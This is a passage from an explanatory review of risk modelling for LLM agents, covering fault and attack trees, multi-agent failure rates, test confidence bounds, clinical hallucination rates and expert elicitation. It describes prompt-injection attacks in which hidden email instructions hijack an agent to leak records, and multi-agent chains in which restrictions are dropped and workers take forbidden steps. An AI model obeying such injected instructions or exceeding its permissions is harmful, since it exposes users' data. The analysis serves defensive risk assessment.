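Failure rates measured separately can mislead when models work together. Across four hierarchy designs, teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol took forbidden steps in 1.0 per cent of tasks, and teams of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 9.4 per cent. When Sol led and Nano did the work, the rate was 24.9 per cent. Sol often left out the restriction when it restated the task. Sol workers seldom took forbidden steps anyway, but Nano workers given the same incomplete instructions did. A fault tree for the mixed team would therefore require Nano's failure rate when it has not been told about the restriction, which a test with complete instructions does not measure.

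The researchers also tested two defences. The first compared every tool call with the user's original request, which a separate component stored outside the chain of agents. It reduced forbidden steps in every configuration and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed a list of permissions down the chain with the task. It stopped the forbidden steps, but the agents narrowed the permissions so much at each handoff that completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. The first defence worked better because it did not rely on the handoffs, where the restriction was being lost.

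Pan and colleagues cite both experiments and call the two effects "correlation failure" and "long-path failure". They add that researchers can use simulated tasks to identify such mechanisms but not to estimate failure rates in the field.

### A failure model with measured inputs

No one appears to have published a complete fault tree, with measured probabilities, for an LLM agent in everyday use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a small model of a system that reads European Chemicals Agency web pages and lists the official hazard statements for a substance. Three LLMs read the same page, and voting software keeps each statement that at least two of them report.

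The researchers wrote the failure logic by hand. The system fails if the voting software fails, or if at least two of the three models do:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × m

Here v is the probability that the voting software fails, and m is the probability that at least two models fail. The system fails at least as often as the voting software, no matter how many models vote.

They evaluated this logic as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on whether its causes have occurred. The office agent's checker could then have one miss rate for messages that fooled the agent and another for the rest. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call this a main advantage of Bayesian networks, but note that it is hard to get well-calibrated figures from experts. An event with three yes-or-no causes may need eight separate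 probabilities.

Each model processed nine substances ten times. The ranges below reflect different starting assumptions in the statistics:

| System | Wrong results | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 0.036 to 0.062 |
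| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

Voting protected well against the weakest model but was not clearly better than the best model alone. If the voting software failed 5 per cent of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

The one wrong vote occurred when Gemini's service failed to respond, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them omitted a statement. The researchers' failure model covered only votes among three models because they had overlooked what the software did with two.

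The results are only weak evidence about whether the two models' failures are dependent. If the failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together in about three runs, and they never did. But all of Gemini's failures came from one of the seven substances with several hazard statements, and all of Qwen's came from three others. Even if the failures were unrelated, there was a 4 in 7 chance that the models would have no failed substance in common.

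Tunctürk and colleagues also varied a common-cause term and found that it mattered less than the voting software. This is partly because they defined the term as a share of the best model's failures, applied to all three models, and the best model hardly ever failed. The term could not represent the two weaker models making the same mistake and outvoting the best one. If all seven of Gemini's failures had coincided with Qwen's, the vote could have failed in about 10 per cent of the runs on those seven substances, compared with about 4 per cent under independence.

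### When an attacker chooses the path

A fixed failure probability suits a tank's float sensor, because the sensor doesn't stick more often when someone wants the tank to overflow. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn, so if their first 100 phishing messages fail, they use what they learned to write the 101st. Treating the attempts as independent and identical would understate the chance of an eventual breach.

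Suppose the office agent accepts 1 in 100 hidden instructions. An attacker who sends 100 unrelated ones has a 63 per cent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker can then send the wording that worked to every company that uses the same agent, and for those companies the first probability in the tree is close to 1 instead of 0.01. With the dependent miss rates, each of these attempts has about a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of extracting a file.

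An attacker also responds to controls. Developers might block nine-tenths of the accidental leaks on one path, but an attacker who finds that path blocked can try another.

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, analyzed a case much like the office agent. They used an attack tree, which works backward from a harm as a fault tree does but breaks it down into things an attacker must achieve. In their hypothetical case, a software developer lets OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, answer customers' emails. The harm is a customer obtaining other customers' records. To cause it, the attacker must both take control of the agent through instructions hidden in an email and have a way to get the records out.

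The analysts rated each method low, moderate or high instead of giving it a probability. If the attacker had several methods for one objective, they used the rating of the easiest method, and if the attacker had to achieve several objectives, they used the rating of the hardest one. The resulting risk was "very high", with a score of 9.

They then added a sandbox that cut off network access for the commands the agent ran. This blocked one way to leak the records, but the score remained 9 because the agent could still email them or put them in the address of an image that the developer's chat program would load automatically. Limiting who could receive email and removing links from the agent's replies lowered the score to 3. Neither control made the hidden instructions less likely to succeed, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

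The rule for objectives that must all succeed is suitably cautious about dependence, since events cannot occur together more often than the rarest of them occurs. The rule for alternative methods is less cautious, because three moderately easy methods pose more risk than one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and they recommend examining all the feasible paths, not only the easiest.

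### Proposals for advanced AI

Other researchers want to use these trees for much larger harms. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) urges AI developers to combine fault trees with event trees, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. The precedent is the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

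Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that starts with the release of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches first on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, then on whether existing defences detect the new method, and finally on whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

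The sample fault tree has the top event "AI-enabled disinformation campaign successfully destabilizes a democratic election". Its suggested branches are that AI produces convincing fake media AND human oversight fails to detect it OR AI-driven targeting delivers it to persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify it. The example has no brackets to show how these events are grouped. AND conventionally takes precedence over OR, so amplification by a platform would be enough to destabilise an election, even without convincing fakes. Presumably the intended meaning is that the fakes are convincing, nobody detects them, and either targeting or amplification spreads them. That version has two cut sets of three events each, and detecting the fakes would interrupt both. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that analysts have to settle the gates before they can calculate a meaningful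 probability.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that fault trees made up of component failures can be insufficient, because an AI system may fail in ways the tree doesn't include. Their method traces causes forward from a system's abilities and backward from possible harms to society. It replaces exact probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The office agent's two paths would fall in the same band, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, if the failures were independent, but dependent failures would move the first path up a band.

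These are proposed methods, with few numerical estimates so far. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that established risk methods are still applied comparatively little to the most advanced AI. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to set out questions for future work, and they do not offer a complete quantitative model of any risk.

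### Using the tree as a map

Like the tank's fault tree, the office agent's tree is useful without numbers. It shows that one wrong permission is enough to cause a leak, and that neither the checker nor the employee would block it. That is a reason to add a barrier on this path whether the true figure is 0.0002 or 0.002.

Suppose the company adds a rule, in ordinary software, that blocks every file transfer to an address outside an approved list. A leak to an unlisted outsider now also requires this rule to fail, so the first cut set grows from three events to four and the second from one to two. The developers have made both paths harder without deciding which was more likely. The rule still needs its own permissions, because otherwise one administrator's mistake could open the folder and change the approved list, defeating both barriers.

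Reviewers can also use the tree to look for common causes. At each AND gate, they can ask what would make all the inputs fail together, such as a shared model, a shared prompt or a summary that both the checker and the employee rely on. They can then add any common cause they find as a separate event. For example, "wording that fools both LLMs" and the employee's miss form a cut set of only two events.

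Software can check part of the map. Chen and colleagues built APSIS, a program that reads the code connecting an agent's steps and looks for faults such as a loop with no exit or a request for human approval at the wrong point. On 135 faulty workflows taken from real bug reports, it found 84 per cent of the bugs, and 91 per cent of its warnings were correct. It also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows. Such a tool can show that a path bypasses the approval step, but it can't show how often an employee will approve a bad message.

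## Missing failure rates and what replaces them

Fault trees and FMEAs need failure rates, such as how often an employee approves a bad message. A fault tree uses them for its basic events and an FMEA for its occurrence scores. An engineer can look up the failure rate of a float sensor, but such figures seldom exist for LLMs and agents. A team therefore has to measure the rate, estimate it or decide without it.

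### Why the figures are hard to get

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they could have happened. Incident reports supply only the number of failures. Suppose one office agent has ten reported leaks over 10 million tasks, and a rival product has two over 100,000. The first leaks once per million tasks and the second once per 50,000, so the product with fewer reports leaks 20 times as often. This is why Pan and colleagues rule out estimating rates from incident reports alone. The companies that run the models hold much of the missing information. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have released some high-level usage statistics, but disclosure is limited, and the public incident databases rely on voluntary reports.

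The counts are also too low, because many failures go unnoticed. An invented sales figure looks like a real one, so it is harder to spot than solvent on the floor. Jackson and colleagues list this masking of errors as one reason classical probabilistic methods fit LLMs poorly. Researchers also do not always look for errors. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found that only two of the 11 studies it reviewed had counted hallucinations (content the model made up) or other errors.

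A measured failure rate can go out of date quickly. An office agent that gets a new model every month, for example, never builds up a year's record of any one version. Pan and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts of a system whenever its prompt, model, tools or workflow changes, since the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

A failure rate measured in one setting does not easily carry over to another. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Some errors depend on local conditions. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an LLM that advised clinicians in African primary care. The LLM flagged an oxygen saturation of 95 per cent as abnormal, which the evaluators considered a misreading at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also read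 "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". A test in a European hospital would probably have missed both problems.

Finally, the most severe failures are often too rare to appear in a test of ordinary length.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the office agent completes 3,000 test tasks and never sends a file to the wrong person. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate p at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance, if the tasks are independent:

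(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.001

The clean test is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. For an agent that handles a million tasks a day, the difference matters:

| Test tasks without a failure | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate, in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
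| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A company whose agent does 200 tasks a day would need 41 years to complete the number of tasks in the last row. A developer with a million tasks a day would need three days, provided somebody noticed every failure.

The bound is reliable only if the test tasks resemble real ones. Suppose the 3,000 tests contained only ordinary mail, but 1 real task in 100 involves an email with a hidden instruction, and the agent obeys half of those instructions. It then fails in 0.5 per cent of real tasks, five times the upper bound calculated from the tests.

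Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. If the 3,000 runs are 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, failures will tend to cluster on the same tasks. The test may then provide little more information about new tasks than 30 runs would, and the bound for 30 runs without a failure is nearly 10 per cent.

Testers can save time by making dangerous conditions common in their tests, which Pan and colleagues call accelerated testing. They might corrupt the agent's memory, make a tool fail or plant hostile content. If 1,000 test emails with hidden instructions produce 20 leaks, the leak rate for such emails is 2 per cent. To get a rate for all tasks, the company also needs to know how often such emails arrive. If 1 task in 100 includes one, the overall rate is 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000. That rate rises tenfold if attackers send ten times as many.

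### What mileage adds to a count

Pan and colleagues demonstrate the value of exposure with data on self-driving cars. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, together with the miles driven. The data cover 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month | Standard error of the monthly trend, after correction |
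|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 1.6 points |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.2 points |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 4.2 points |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 2.3 points |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its rate was seven times as high because its cars drove far fewer miles.

To find out whether the companies were improving, Pan and colleagues fitted a model in which the expected number of disengagements in month t is the mileage x multiplied by a rate that can rise or fall steadily:

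expected disengagements = x × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate and β is the monthly trend, so a negative β means improvement. Waymo's β was −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, which puts it 1.9 standard errors below zero. This looks like a weak improvement.

That standard error assumes that the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Waymo had about nine disengagements a month, so the variance of its counts should also have been about nine. The actual variance was 2.03 times what the model predicted, perhaps because bad months cluster or because the routes and the fleet change. To allow for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it to 0.016. Waymo's trend was then only 1.3 standard errors from zero, too close to distinguish from no change. The improvements at Cruise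 and Pony AI were still distinguishable from no change after the same correction.

The analysis concludes only that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. It also has limits that better statistics cannot remove. A disengagement is not a crash, and the count leaves out dangerous driving when nobody takes over. A company could also lower its disengagement rate by moving to easier roads.

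### What an agent's log would have to record

The same models would work for agents, but Pan and colleagues know of no collection of field records that would support them. Someone would first have to define the failure, such as "a file reaches a person whom the employee did not name". Adapted from their requirements, the office agent's log would then need to record:

- every task, including the successful ones, with its exposure in hours or tool calls
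- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and permission rules in use
- what the agent read, which tools it called and what it changed in its memory
- each permission check, human intervention and handoff to another agent
- the effects outside the system, such as messages sent
- each failure, with its severity, whether anyone reversed it, and the later repair

The version numbers would let an analyst compare rates before and after a repair, as the monthly trend does for cars. The company can mask sensitive text in the log as long as enough remains to reconstruct an event.

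For this failure, completed tasks would be a more informative unit of exposure than tool calls. If a new version of the agent makes twice as many tool calls for the same work and leaks just as many files, its leak rate per call halves, although employees are no safer.

### Measured error rates in clinical notes

Failure rates are easier to measure when an LLM has one bounded task and people can check its output against a source. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied notes that an LLM wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to compare prompts and workflows for GPT-4. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could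 change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Error | Sentences examined | Sentences with the error | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 |

Omissions were more common, but hallucinations were more often major (44 per cent, against 17 per cent of omissions).

Asgari and colleagues then graded the major errors by likelihood and severity. Their five severity classes take into account both the harm and the number of patients affected. The lowest class, "minor", covers a brief upset or a quickly healing injury to one patient. The higher classes are "significant", "considerable", "major" (which includes the death of one patient) and "catastrophic" (which includes the deaths of several).

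The researchers used the counts to revise their design decisions. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 in an earlier experiment with a structured prompt, so they did not pursue this approach further. A series of changes to another prompt cut major omissions from 61 to zero.

That zero came from 25 notes, so major omissions could still occur in about 11 per cent of notes. On the framework's likelihood scale, "very low" means below 1 per cent and "medium" starts at 10 per cent, so 25 notes without a major omission cannot establish which of the three lowest levels applies. The researchers also compared successive prompts on the same consultations, so the best prompt may partly fit those consultations and do worse on new ones. They tested only one LLM. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments were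 meant to improve its product.

These rates depend on the unit counted. The 191 hallucinated sentences could have affected at most 42 per cent of the 450 notes, and the true share was lower because some notes contained several. The fact-extraction experiment alone had 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a way to flag errors in medical summaries, contrasts rates of 1 to 2 per cent in controlled note generation with another study in which 42 per cent of summaries had at least one hallucination. Much of that gap could arise because one study counted sentences and the other counted whole summaries. The African study counted responses, and 50 of 1,469 contained a hallucination (3.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 to 4.5).

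Few studies have counted failures this way. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Six analysed the models' failures, four of those six counted them, and one study assessed the risk to patients. Of the 18 studies that reported the size of their human evaluation, ten used 50 documents or fewer. The review cites a recommendation of at least 130 documents for tools that support clinical decisions. Even if a tool made no errors in 130 documents, its true error rate could still be about 2 per cent.

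### Letters and verbal scales

When nobody has measured a failure rate, many teams use verbal levels, as OpenAI's analysts did with their letter ratings for Codex. Such ratings work best when raters apply defined levels to real output. Bednarczyk and colleagues did this with five-point scales in their FMECA of discharge summaries. But the 36 summaries came from only four patients, so the raters' agreement is weak evidence for any particular occurrence score.

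A known flaw of likelihood levels is that one level can cover very different rates. Asgari and colleagues' "very low" includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million. A clinic that writes 1,000 notes a year would see five errors at the first rate and almost certainly none at the second, and might manage either. A product that writes a million notes would produce 5,000 errors at the first rate and one at the second. The level also hides the quality of the evidence, since "low" looks the same in a risk matrix whether it rests on 3,000 clean tests or on a hunch. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a similar problem with numerical scores, which can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

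### Expert estimates

Expert elicitation replaces missing data with specialists' estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a protocol called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval for every quantity in a risk model, under a procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. The nuclear industry also relies on expert estimates where the links between causes and harm are too complex to calculate.

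Expert estimates work best when the experts have records of something similar. A company's mail administrators could probably estimate well how many hostile emails reach the office agent, because they see such emails every week. They have no comparable experience of how next month's model will respond to those emails.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, then held a discussion and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage done, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Multiplying wide ranges produces even wider ones. If estimates run from 10 to 1,000 attackers and from 10 to 1,000 attempts by each, the number of attacks could be anywhere from 100 to a million. The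 experts also disagreed more about AI systems that could perform harder tasks.

The researchers also had LLMs play the experts. The LLMs gave similar probabilities to the humans but often much lower quantities, so they predicted less total risk. They also expressed less uncertainty. The scenario has no known outcome, so nobody can tell which group was more accurate. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which examines LLM panels as a source of risk estimates, cites evidence that LLMs approach the accuracy of human crowds in forecasting. That evidence comes from events whose outcomes researchers could later check, which is seldom possible for a rare catastrophe.

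### Scenarios and underwriting

Experts can only estimate the likelihood of events that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep identifying new ones. One team writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. An agency combines their figures with estimates from events that have already occurred, publishes the result and commissions the next story.

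Carpenter and colleagues want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible. Their precedent is an exercise under the US terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers had to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spread radioactive caesium in Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the hour and the wind.

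They also calculate how much an analyst who relies on history would miss. Let λ be the yearly frequency of an imagined event, ξ its average cost, and π the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. The analyst then underestimates the expected yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If an event happens once in 100 years and costs $50 million, and the analyst has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of it, the shortfall is 0.8 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $400,000 a year.

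The method suits an event that has never happened but consists of familiar parts. An insurer could estimate the cost of a leak of the office agent's redundancy plans from past legal fees and settlements. The frequency of such a leak is much harder to estimate, and the Atlanta exercise helps little because its questions to insurers were mainly about losses.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses are not checked against reality. In their model, the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so they widen the estimate's range without shifting it. But if underwriters tend to overestimate vivid disasters, further rounds will repeat the error. Overestimates could lead a regulator to delay or ban a useful technology. Analysts may also underestimate risk, since working through many stories may make them overconfident about what nobody has yet imagined. The formula uses the underwriters'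 λ and ξ as the standard for judging the other analyst, so it cannot show whose estimate is closer to the truth.

### Rules that ignore likelihood

Some decisions do not need a failure rate. Gutfraind and Bier suggest choosing from their catalogue of strategies based on how much harm a failure could do, what resources the project has, and whether anyone might attack it. A simple reporting tool for trained staff may need only sound basic design, such as access control and a safe state to fall back on. A complex product that faces hostile users may also justify automatic monitoring, an incident team and a formal hazard analysis.

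According to Ziosi and colleagues, the developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds. They judge whether a risk is acceptable by what the model can do, without estimating how often anyone will use it to cause harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, because a model may improve after the assessment, testers may fail to bring out its full ability, and users may bypass the safeguards.

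Such rules are most convincing when the harm is irreversible and the barrier has few drawbacks. Removing the office agent's permission to delete backups has almost no drawbacks, so the company doesn't need to know how often the agent would misuse it. Pan and colleagues similarly advise developers to keep irreversible actions behind a control until that control has been shown to work in practice.

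The rules give little help when protection is expensive. Suppose a second approval takes 30 seconds for each of a million messages, or about 8,300 hours in total. At $40 an hour, that costs about $330,000. The company loses money if the approvals prevent only one $100,000 leak, but comes out well ahead if they prevent 100 such leaks, which would have cost $10 million. A rule that ignores likelihood leads to the same decision in both cases. Gutfraind and Bier accept that probabilistic methods may lead to more cost-effective controls once data accumulate.

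The approval step can supply some of those data. Suppose the mail software counts both drafts and rejections, and employees reject 12 of 4,000 drafts for a wrong recipient. The measured error rate is 0.3 per cent, which is a minimum because employees will miss some wrong addresses. If they catch 80 per cent of planted errors in a test, and real errors are about as easy to spot, the agent probably chose the wrong recipient about 15 times.
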